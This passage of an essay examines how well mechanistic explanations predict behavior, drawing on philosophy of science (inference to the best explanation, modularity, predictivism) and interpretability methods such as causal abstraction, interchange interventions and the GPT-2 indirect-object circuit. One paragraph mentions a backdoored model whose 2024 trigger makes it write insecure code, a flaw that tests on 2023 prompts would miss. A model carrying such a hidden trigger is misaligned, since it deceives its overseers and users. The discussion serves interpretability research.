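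People on internet forums call this the "gears" argument. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of attaching a motor to the crank of a gearbox that people have only turned by hand. A statistical model of the hand-turned gearbox has no data on the motor's speeds, but according to the essay this "won't be a problem" for someone who knows what the gears look like. That claim is too confident, because a drawing of the gears doesn't show the speeds and loads at which their teeth break. Predicting how the gearbox will behave requires knowing both how the parts are arranged and how each part behaves at the new speed.

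The essay also gives a real example from economics, the Phillips curve. Records covering almost a century showed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps reasoned from the decisions of individual workers and firms, and predicted that the relationship would break down once people came to expect the inflation. They published this prediction before the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high, so they could not have fitted their explanation to that outcome. Robert Lucas argued more generally in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust to the new one. In Woodward's terms, the Phillips curve was not invariant under the intervention that policymakers had in mind. Still, this is one celebrated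 success, and many other predictions that economists derived from individual behavior turned out wrong.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reason for believing a neural network's outputs. Extrinsic reasons include the network's track record and knowledge of its training, and they are the only reasons people have for believing an oracle that never explains itself. The other kind is the content of an explanation drawn from the network's internal workings. The pump example suggests that this distinction is less sharp than it looks, because the content of an explanation is credible only if the parts it mentions also have track records. Valves have excellent track records, but the components of a new neural network may have hardly any.

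### Inference to the best explanation

Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that induction is itself inference to the best explanation. This reverses the order described so far, in which people first learn by induction how parts behave and then combine the results into an explanation. When we observe As that are B and infer that all As are B, he thought, we do so because this explains our observations better than rival hypotheses, such as that someone rigged the sample. If a rigged sample were the better explanation, we wouldn't generalize, however many cases we had seen.

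Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) distinguishes the likeliest explanation, the one with the most support, from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton argued that we use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, which is a bolder claim than the nearly empty one that we infer the likeliest explanation. A tester who asks why the gauge rises by exactly 2 bar each time will think of a piston that forces in the same amount of air at every turn. This explanation gives the tester a reason to ask how much air the tank can hold, which the line $P = 2N$ doesn't.

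Bas van Fraassen had already objected to inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He pointed out that we can only choose among the explanations somebody has thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. Suppose the tester considers only two explanations, that the tank has no valve and that it has a valve set to 10 bar, when it actually has a faulty weld that splits at 9 bar. Whichever explanation the tester chooses, he won't predict the split. Van Fraassen also argued that we shouldn't give a hypothesis more probability than Bayes' theorem does just for explaining the evidence well, because someone who does this can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

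Lipton answered the objection about the bad lot by pointing out that scientists use background theories to rank hypotheses. If they rank reliably, as van Fraassen seemed willing to grant for the sake of argument, those theories must be largely true. Scientists chose those theories from earlier lots, so the earlier lots can't all have been bad. This answer works better for valves and welds, where background knowledge is extensive, than in a young field. The argument about bets allows a compromise, in which people use explanatory considerations to help set a hypothesis's initial probability and then use Bayes' theorem to update it on new evidence.

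This dispute matters less for judging a prediction than it may seem. Van Fraassen doubted that success justifies belief in things nobody can observe, but he allowed scientists to accept that a theory is right about everything observable, including things nobody has observed yet, such as the pressure after eight turns. His worry about the bad lot is still relevant to the prediction, because it is a reason to look for other parts that could matter before settling on the valve.

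### When modularity fails

Nancy Cartwright denies that all causal systems are modular. In *Modularity*, she calls modular systems "epistemically convenient" because an experimenter can vary one cause, hold the rest fixed and watch the effect. Suppose that the pump and the valve share a metal housing, and a stronger pump heats the valve's spring until it opens at 8 bar. Replacing $S = 2N$ with $S = 3N$ then changes the equation for $V$ as well, so the table's prediction of 10 bar is wrong. Backup parts, which take over when another part fails, cause a related problem.

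Woodward concedes much of this for biology, agreeing in *Mechanistic Explanation* with the philosopher John Dupré that many biological systems plausibly do not fit the mechanistic pattern well. In social science, the parts may be hard to separate. *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011), a blog post about applying the theory to sociology, observes that most mechanisms there don't seem to consist of several independent components.

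But the original prediction needs less than full modularity. Turning the crank eight times changes $N$ without replacing any part of the system, so the prediction requires only that the three equations still hold at the new value. Full modularity becomes necessary for predicting the effect of a new pump or a missing valve.

One can also check for interactions between parts. A comment on the forum essay gives the example of dividing a gearbox into two smaller ones. Someone must first do the work of verifying that there is "no hidden crosstalk" between the halves, and can then predict what one half will do when a hammer hits the other. If the check reveals an interaction, such as heat from the pump reaching the spring, the equations can include it. This works when there are few interactions. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, and if most of those pairs interact, describing the system as separate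 parts loses most of its usefulness for prediction.

### When a false model predicts better

Another objection comes from statistics. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that a model known to be false can predict better than the true one. The reason lies in how prediction error breaks down. If $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction that a fitted model gives for a new case, then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f(x)).$$

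A model's prediction error has three parts. The first is noise that no model can remove. The second, bias, comes from having the wrong kind of model. The third comes from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. A true model has no bias, but if it has more parameters to estimate than a simpler, wrong model, the added estimation error may exceed the bias it avoids.

In the tank example, suppose each degree above the average room temperature adds 0.1 bar, and readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. The testers took their four measurements at 1 degree above average, 1 below, 1 below and 1 above. They want to predict the pressure after three turns on a day 1 degree warmer than average, and they have to estimate every coefficient from the four readings.

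| Source of error | True model (turns and temperature) | False model (turns only) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Estimating the effect of a turn | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Estimating the effect of temperature | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.3875 | 0.335 |

The false model predicts better because the effect of temperature is real but too small to estimate accurately from four noisy readings. If the testers repeated the whole set ten times, the error from estimating the effect would fall to about 0.006, less than the false model's bias of 0.010, and the true model would predict slightly better.

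Shmueli lists the conditions that favor the simpler model: noisy data, small effects for the variables left out, predictors that are strongly correlated with each other, and a small sample or a narrow range of the left-out variables. The narrow range matters most for untried conditions. Between one and four turns the valve never opens, so leaving it out of the model adds no error. At eight turns, leaving it out causes an error of 6 bar, which adds 36 to the expected squared error, far more than anything in the table. The calculation that favored the simple model applies to new cases like the old ones.

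The four readings also contain no information about the valve's opening pressure. The figure of 10 bar comes from tests of other valves. Shmueli's result is therefore a good argument against fitting a complicated model to a small record, but not against using a well-measured fact about a part from other tests. If people knew the opening pressure only to within 5 bar, using it would introduce a large error.

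Shmueli is surely right that people too readily assume that a good explanation predicts well. She cites a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals, which found 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, only seven of which had built or tested their predictions properly. False theories can also be useful for a long time. Navigators kept using Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy long after astronomers had rejected it, but they were predicting the same kind of observations that it had always fitted.

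### When only running the system will do

Someone might know every part of a system and still be unable to work out what it will do. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay, raises this objection to attempts to predict advanced AI from its internals. It relies on the idea of computational irreducibility, taken from an ecology article by Beckage and colleagues. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its future state is to let it run through all the steps. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without waiting for it to go around the sun a million times. Even simple, fully known rules with no randomness can produce an irreducible system. People can often explain in hindsight how such a system reached its state, but that explanation may not help them predict the next one, which directly challenges Hempel's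 symmetry between explanation and prediction.

According to the essay, large AI systems interacting with their surroundings are plausibly irreducible, and the most efficient way to predict what one will do in an environment is to run it there. The essay supports this by analogy with ecosystems and brains but doesn't prove it. Having to run the system is no obstacle for a single input, since anyone with the network and the input can compute the output, but it is a problem when the environment doesn't exist yet or would be dangerous to try, as when testing whether a tank bursts at 16 bar.

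A system's overall behavior can be predictable even when its detailed behavior is irreducible. Beckage and colleagues point out that the gas law gives the pressure of a gas even though nobody can follow every molecule. A reader commenting on their essay adds the example of the chess program AlphaZero. People can't predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it chooses them can predict that it will win. Beckage and colleagues accept that such coarse predictions are possible but say they are limited in scope. They cite the prediction that most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, and call exact successes of this kind extremely rare.

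How much this limitation matters depends on what someone needs to know. The air entering the tank is turbulent, and no one can calculate its swirls in advance. But the valve keeps the pressure from going above 10 bar however the air swirls and whatever the rhythm of the cranking. A buyer who wants to know whether a tank built to hold 12 bar is safe needs only that limit. Knowing how the valve works can't replace running the pump when the question is about a detail that the limit doesn't determine, such as exactly how the gauge flickers during the eighth turn.

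## Testing a claimed mechanism inside a neural network

An engineer can check the tank's relief valve by unscrewing it and testing it on a bench. With a neural network, we know the arithmetic but can be unsure what it accomplishes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes that arithmetic, rather than just giving the same answers.

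### Stating the hypothesis

Psychologists give children and apes a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one of them matches. An obvious way to solve it is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. These are structural equations like the ones for the pump, and they don't yet refer to any network. To turn them into a mechanistic hypothesis, a researcher has to specify which parts of a network hold $B_1$ and $B_2$.

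Consider a small network whose inputs are zeros and ones, simplified from an example that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3),$$

$$y = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|.$$

The network's answer is "yes" when $y = 0$. A researcher might claim that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold $B_1$, because both are zero exactly when the first pair matches, and that $h_3$ and $h_4$ hold $B_2$.

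The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on its variables has the same result as the corresponding intervention on the network. In symbols,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the small model, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is its counterpart in the small model. The function $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the small model's variables. So changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the small model and running it.

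### Interchange interventions

The usual way to check this is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. In the example it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 0, 1, 1). The first pair differs and the second matches, so $y = 1$ and the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, say (0, 0, 1, 0). Now the first pair matches and the second differs. The answer is again "no".
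3. Run the base input again, but overwrite $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the source run. All four activations are now zero, so $y = 0$ and the answer is "yes".
4. Make the same swap in the small model. It takes $B_1 = 1$ from the source and $B_2 = 1$ from the base, so $C = 1$, which also means "yes".

Without the swap, the network doesn't answer "yes" to either input, so a "yes" after the swap can't be a repeat of its answer to one of them. The swap also uses a value that the network produces on some input, whereas ablating a component by setting it to zero may put it in a state it never normally reaches.

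Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the small model give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) still describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. A network can answer every input correctly and still score badly on it. For example, a second network might record whether the first pair matches but never use the record, and work out the answer directly from all four inputs. It is right on all 16 possible inputs. But swapping the recorded value never changes its output, while the small model's output changes whenever the two inputs differ in $B_1$. They differ in half of all pairs of inputs, so the accuracy for $B_1$ is 50%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) has a similar example, a network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs but has an accuracy of only 81.25%,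 because 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong result. Since both networks are correct on every possible input, no record of their behavior could have revealed these mismatches.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own separate set of neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs, they could not find a set of neurons that held $B_1$. They found it after rotating the coordinates of a layer's activations, so that each new coordinate combined the activations of multiple neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until swaps have the effects that the small model predicts. This makes the search practical, but it also means that the method optimizes for the result that would confirm the hypothesis.

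### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The model is tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They measured its preference by the logit difference, the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". Across 100,000 such sentences the average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

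Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. To find the heads responsible, they worked backward from the output. They replaced what one head contributed with what it produced for a sentence with three unrelated names, let the change travel only along chosen paths, and looked for a large drop in the logit difference. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups, of which these three carry out the main steps:

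- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They look back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) work at the last word. They pick up this record and turn the attention of the name mover heads away from John.
- Name mover heads also work at the last word. They look back at the names and copy the one they attend to, normally Mary, to the output.

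The remaining groups include heads that detect the repetition by another route, heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over when someone removes the name movers. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid, using inputs in which the two signals conflicted. Both had an effect, but the position mattered more.

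Faithfulness here means how well the circuit does the task without the other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same form but three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name is repeated. They left the MLPs running. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value.

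A circuit can score high on this measure without including everything the network uses. A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer still came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still performed alike. Their performance was similar when the removed heads were a random selection or a whole group, but a search for the worst selections found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore describes the intact model fairly well but doesn't reliably predict what happens when particular combinations of heads are removed.

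The researchers used the circuit to predict which inputs would cause errors. If the model relies on repetition, repeating Mary's name as well should make it less accurate. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

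### Many circuits for one behavior

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tests like these can ever rule out all but one explanation. It uses networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits and then for interpretations of them. Of all the possible circuits in the network, 85 computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, about 45,500 in all. They then reversed the order, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

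As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, but a similar thing happens in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic circuit search on five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D, some other words and A B C again, the right continuation is D. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran each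 search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a good deal, even within a band. Depending on the model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% to 79.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6% to 76.3%. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds different samples of one mechanism, rather than separate mechanisms for rare and common words. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue. Their procedure detected the difference in the six models where direct ablation had confirmed separate mechanisms.

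Calling these circuits "interchangeable" slightly overstates the result. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones, probably because the circuits for common words are smaller. The scores also depend on how much of the network the researchers leave running, so a faithfulness score means little without that information. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only the selected connections.

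### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without some such restriction, passing the test doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. If a network solves a task, any algorithm for that task that would fit into the network passes every interchange test under some mapping. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that produce it. Roughly, a flexible enough mapping can recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and select new activations that make the network produce that output.

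Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. They compared Pythia models with a small causal model of the indirect object task, which had one inner variable for the order of the names. When they used a neural network as a flexible mapping, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task at all, so the accuracy can't have come from a mechanism for doing it. When they used rotations as the mapping, accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to 100% only at the end.

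The flexible mapping did badly when the researchers fitted it on one set of names and tested it on another, because it had learned to produce the right outputs for particular names. Testing a mapping on new inputs is therefore a useful safeguard, although Sutter and colleagues caution that they have no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be.

### Switching on an unused path

Even a simple mapping can mislead. Researchers often copy only the part of a component's activations that lies along one direction, since a single direction may carry a single variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a network with three hidden activations that outputs whatever number it receives:

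$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The input affects the output only through $h_3$. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally changes the base activations to (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if that direction carried the input. This happens because the copy turns part of the difference in $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$, which activates a path that the network never uses.

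They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, where they used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the position signal. One direction, in the MLP of layer 8, reduced the logit difference by 46.7% when they copied along it. Copying the activations of the entire MLP increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream did much better on this check, with a reduction of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

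Comparing a direction with the whole component can thus catch the problem with little work. The size of the edit is a less reliable clue. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that copying along a direction never changes the activations by more than the full difference between the two runs, but can still open an unused path.

Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such a direction may still be meaningful, and that it lets people predict and control the output. It does let them do so when they edit along the direction. But someone who thinks the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ carries the input will also expect the network to keep working without $h_3$, and removing $h_3$ would reduce the output to zero.

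### Which ambiguities matter for prediction

If two explanations agree on every counterfactual relevant to a decision, the person making it doesn't have to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to know the XOR network's output on zeros and ones can use any of its thousands of explanations, because all of them predict the correct output for the four possible inputs. But an engineer who plans to remove a neuron does have to choose, because the explanations differ on which neurons matter.

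The differences between the copying circuits are also mostly harmless, because removing any one of the 75 leaves the model almost unable to copy. But a researcher would be wrong to treat the circuit for rare words as a separate mechanism and expect that altering its special connections would leave the copying of common words unaffected.

Unrestricted mappings are a much more serious problem for prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result of Sutter and colleagues, and agree that in a minimal sense the network implements each of those algorithms, because the mapping makes it possible to control the network in the cases it covers. They deny that this makes every such algorithm a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't observed. Suppose that a child has solved the task of the two pairs with shapes and faces. If she compares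 the items within each pair and then compares the results, she should also solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can compare the arrows in the same way. A network that implements an algorithm should likewise apply it to new inputs, but a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works gives no reason to expect this. This is an argument for simple mappings such as rotations, though some small networks store variables in ways that no rotation reveals. Researchers have since used variables found with linear mappings to predict a model's errors.

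Interchange interventions, like the behavioral record, are limited to inputs somebody has tried, because they can only copy values the network produced on those inputs. If a researcher studied the model with the 2024 trigger using only prompts set in 2023, no swap would introduce the internal value that 2024 produces. The hypothesis that the model always writes secure code could then reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

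## Comparing hypotheses that predicted new behavior with ones fitted afterwards

Researchers often find a circuit by adjusting a candidate until it fits a network's behavior. If the circuit then scores well on that same behavior, philosophers call the success accommodation. Sometimes researchers instead use a proposed mechanism to correctly predict how the network will respond to an unusual input before trying it. This is a novel prediction, and most people find it more impressive. Predictivism is the view that a result supports a hypothesis more strongly when researchers used the hypothesis to predict the result than when they fitted the hypothesis to it.

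According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the 1840s that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

### What makes a prediction new

A result has temporal novelty if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the hypothesis. It has use-novelty if the theorist didn't use it to build the hypothesis, even if it was already known. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts long before Einstein explained why, so the drift had no temporal novelty. Some historians argue that it had use-novelty, because he didn't use it to construct general relativity. The bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919 was new in both senses.

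Most philosophers now care about use-novelty, because the date on which someone noticed a fact seems irrelevant to what it supports. But use-novelty is harder to verify than a date, since a theorist who knows a result may tailor a theory to it without realizing it. This is a practical problem with neural networks because anyone with the weights can run the network in seconds, so a researcher may well have seen the "predicted" behavior months earlier.

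Strong predictivism is the view that predicting data is better in itself than fitting a hypothesis to them afterwards, and weak predictivism is the view that prediction is usually a sign of something else that is good. In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason gives the hypothesis its extra support. Without such a reason, a lucky guess would get no extra support from being made before the data were seen. Keynes's argument counts against strong predictivism but is compatible with weak predictivism. Few philosophers now reject the weak view, and the main disagreement is about what successful prediction is a sign of.

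### Maher's coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines two people who each predict that the 100th toss of an ordinary coin will be heads. The first watches 99 tosses and lists the results before predicting the last one. The second predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. The people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the 100th toss at about one half in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

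A smaller example shows the reasoning. Suppose that one person in 1,000 can reliably predict coin tosses and everyone else guesses. A guesser calls ten tosses correctly with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. After ten correct calls made in advance,

$$P(\text{reliable}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times (1/2)^{10}} \approx 0.51.$$

The chance that the eleventh call is also right is then $0.51 + 0.49 \times 0.5$, or about 0.75. But anyone can write down ten tosses after watching them, so a list made that way leaves the probability of reliability at 0.001 and the chance of a correct eleventh call at 0.5005. Both people have given the same ten results and may make the same call on the eleventh toss, but only the results given in advance are evidence that the method behind them is reliable.

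Maher proves that prediction has this advantage under certain assumptions, including that we are unsure whether the method is reliable and that someone having seen the data is not itself evidence about the outcome. The second assumption fails if an experimenter shows people the first 99 tosses only when the 100th was heads, and the advantage can then disappear.

Maher thinks the history of chemistry fits his account. In 1871, Mendeleev published a table of 62 elements with gaps, and described three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Chemists were skeptical, but once two of the three had been found, they expected the third to be found too. Adding two elements to a list of 62 is too small a change to explain their new confidence, so Maher concludes that they had come to trust Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns. However, Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field*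 that some of Mendeleev's predictions were wrong, and that it remains unclear how much the correct ones persuaded chemists compared with the table's fit to known facts.

Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. The watcher and the caller both say that the alternation will continue, and now we trust them about equally. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the truth of one part of a hypothesis gives us reason to believe the others. It doesn't if the hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, as a random-looking list of tosses seems to be. The caller's success with such a list suggests that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses, whereas everyone can see the connection in an alternating sequence. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall also denies that Maher has shown that the order of theory and evidence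 matters in any scientifically significant way.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. Hitting a distant target is evidence of good aim, unless the archer painted the target around the arrow. Similarly, a theorist whose theory fits data it wasn't designed to fit probably has methods that tend to lead to true theories. White considers this a strong form of predictivism because even well-informed scientists can't fully tell how reliable their methods are, so a successful prediction gives them further evidence of that reliability.

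The coin example also leaves out the number of people who tried. If 1,000 people each guess ten tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets every toss right. Someone who meets only the winner has little evidence that anybody can predict coins. Douglas and Magnus make a similar point about a community of coin-flip forecasters, comparing the successful one to a lottery winner.

### What fitting can hide

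Peter Lipton argued that people may fudge a theory to fit a result they already know. Chemists once thought that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the measurements but clashed with what else people knew about weight. Critics could point to the clash directly, without asking whether the theory or the measurements came first. Lipton replied that scientists are poor judges of how well their own repairs fit, so learning that they had to make one is useful evidence.

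Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify a more measurable danger, overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable parameters fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. The Akaike Information Criterion, a formula for balancing fit against simplicity, gives a model the score

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k,$$

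where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Successful prediction is evidence that a model hasn't overfitted, but Hitchcock and Sober think it has no further value for someone who can calculate the scores. Douglas and Magnus reply that the formula depends on assumptions it can't check itself. For example, researchers can make a complicated model look simple by writing in values for most of its parameters beforehand.

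Worrall also looks at free parameters, which are values that a theory's core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands then support the claim that sodium light is a wave with this wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to believe that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, the single-slit pattern supports the wave theory itself. On this view, how data support a theory depends on whether the theorist needed them to fill in the theory, not on whether the theory or the data came first.

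Worrall's distinction is useful for tests in which researchers search a network for a variable. Even choosing one direction in a layer with 1,000 dimensions means setting 999 free parameters. If a researcher fits the direction to a set of swaps and reports high accuracy on those same swaps, the result shows where the variable is, assuming the network has it, but is much weaker evidence that the network has it at all. The perfect accuracy that Sutter and colleagues got on untrained networks is an extreme example. Success on inputs not used in the search would support both the claim that the network has the variable and the claim about where it is, as the single slit supports the wave theory.

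### Fitting that deserves trust

Some philosophers held that data can never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Ronald Giere argued that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. In reply, Deborah Mayo distinguishes a method that always produces a hypothesis that fits the data from a hypothesis that would fit the data even if it were false. A teacher who averages a class's test scores will get a figure that fits the scores, whatever they are, but a wrong average would not fit them. The scores are therefore excellent evidence for the average, even though the teacher derived it entirely from them.

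Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, judges evidence by how severely it tests a hypothesis. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and would be very unlikely to fit so well if it were false. Her example is a dent in her 1976 Camaro. People searched near the site of the accident for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and found one. When police had the driver back up into the Camaro again, the fin fitted perfectly, and it had silver paint chips on it. The hypothesis that this driver had caused the dent came from the evidence, but the match still supports it because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for an innocent car to match so well.

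A researcher who searches 20 unrelated factors for a correlation, and accepts any correlation that chance would produce only 5% of the time, has a 64% chance of finding at least one. A hypothesis based on that correlation fits the data but hasn't passed a severe test.

New predictions can also be weak tests of a theory. Mayo points out that the 1919 starlight measurements severely tested only the part of general relativity that concerns the deflection of light. The light could have bent by the measured amount even if the rest of the theory were false.

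### When it matters who knew what

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) uses a hypothetical murder case, closely based on a real one in California, to show how the order of events can change the weight of evidence. Police saw a man running from a park where someone had just stabbed a drug dealer. He had the victim's blood on his clothes, a witness had seen nobody else, and he refused to answer questions. Starting from even odds, Mortera and Thompson calculate a 97% probability that he is the killer.

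Two more pieces of evidence then turn up. The man says he saw "a huge Samoan guy" do it, and Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. A DNA profile from the scene matches neither him nor the victim, and is about 300 times as probable if it came from a Samoan as if it came from someone of another group. The probability that the man is guilty falls to 36% if he didn't know about the DNA result when he told his story, but stays above 90% if he did.

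A rough calculation explains the difference. The earlier evidence gives odds of about 38 to 1 that he is guilty. In the model, a guilty man who hasn't heard about the DNA blames a Samoan 5% of the time, while an innocent witness does so only if the killer really was Samoan, a 1% probability. His statement therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 5. The DNA then divides them by 300, leaving about 0.6 to 1. But a guilty man who knows about the DNA is certain to blame a Samoan, so his statement is then only weak evidence.

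Some of these figures are the authors' judgments, and the result depends heavily on them. They considered using 1% instead of 5%, but chose the higher figure because a liar might pick a Samoan based on a stereotype of big, tough men. With 1%, the same rough calculation gives only about an 11% probability of guilt.

Mortera and Thompson conclude that neither old nor new evidence is inherently better. The man's statement can come before or after the DNA evidence, but the order doesn't change how much the blood on his clothes counts as evidence, because the blood is equally probable whenever he tells his story. Order matters only where knowledge of one item could have shaped another. This seems right, and it answers Mill's objection. We can hold that support depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and still accept that who knew what affects those probabilities.

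### How predictions go wrong

Researchers usually want their predictions to come true, and Syrjänen (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that this creates as many problems as fitting does. Researchers who start with a hypothesis can try several statistical tests, leave out inconvenient cases, stop collecting data once the result looks good, or not report predictions that failed. In one survey of social and personality psychologists, 84% admitted that they had at least once reported only the studies that worked, and 66% that they had decided whether to collect more data after looking at the results. Across several surveys, an average of 43% admitted that they had at least once presented a hypothesis built from the results as if they had started with it. These figures don't show how often researchers do such things, but they suggest that a result described as "predicted"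 in a paper may not have been predicted in advance or tested and reported fairly.

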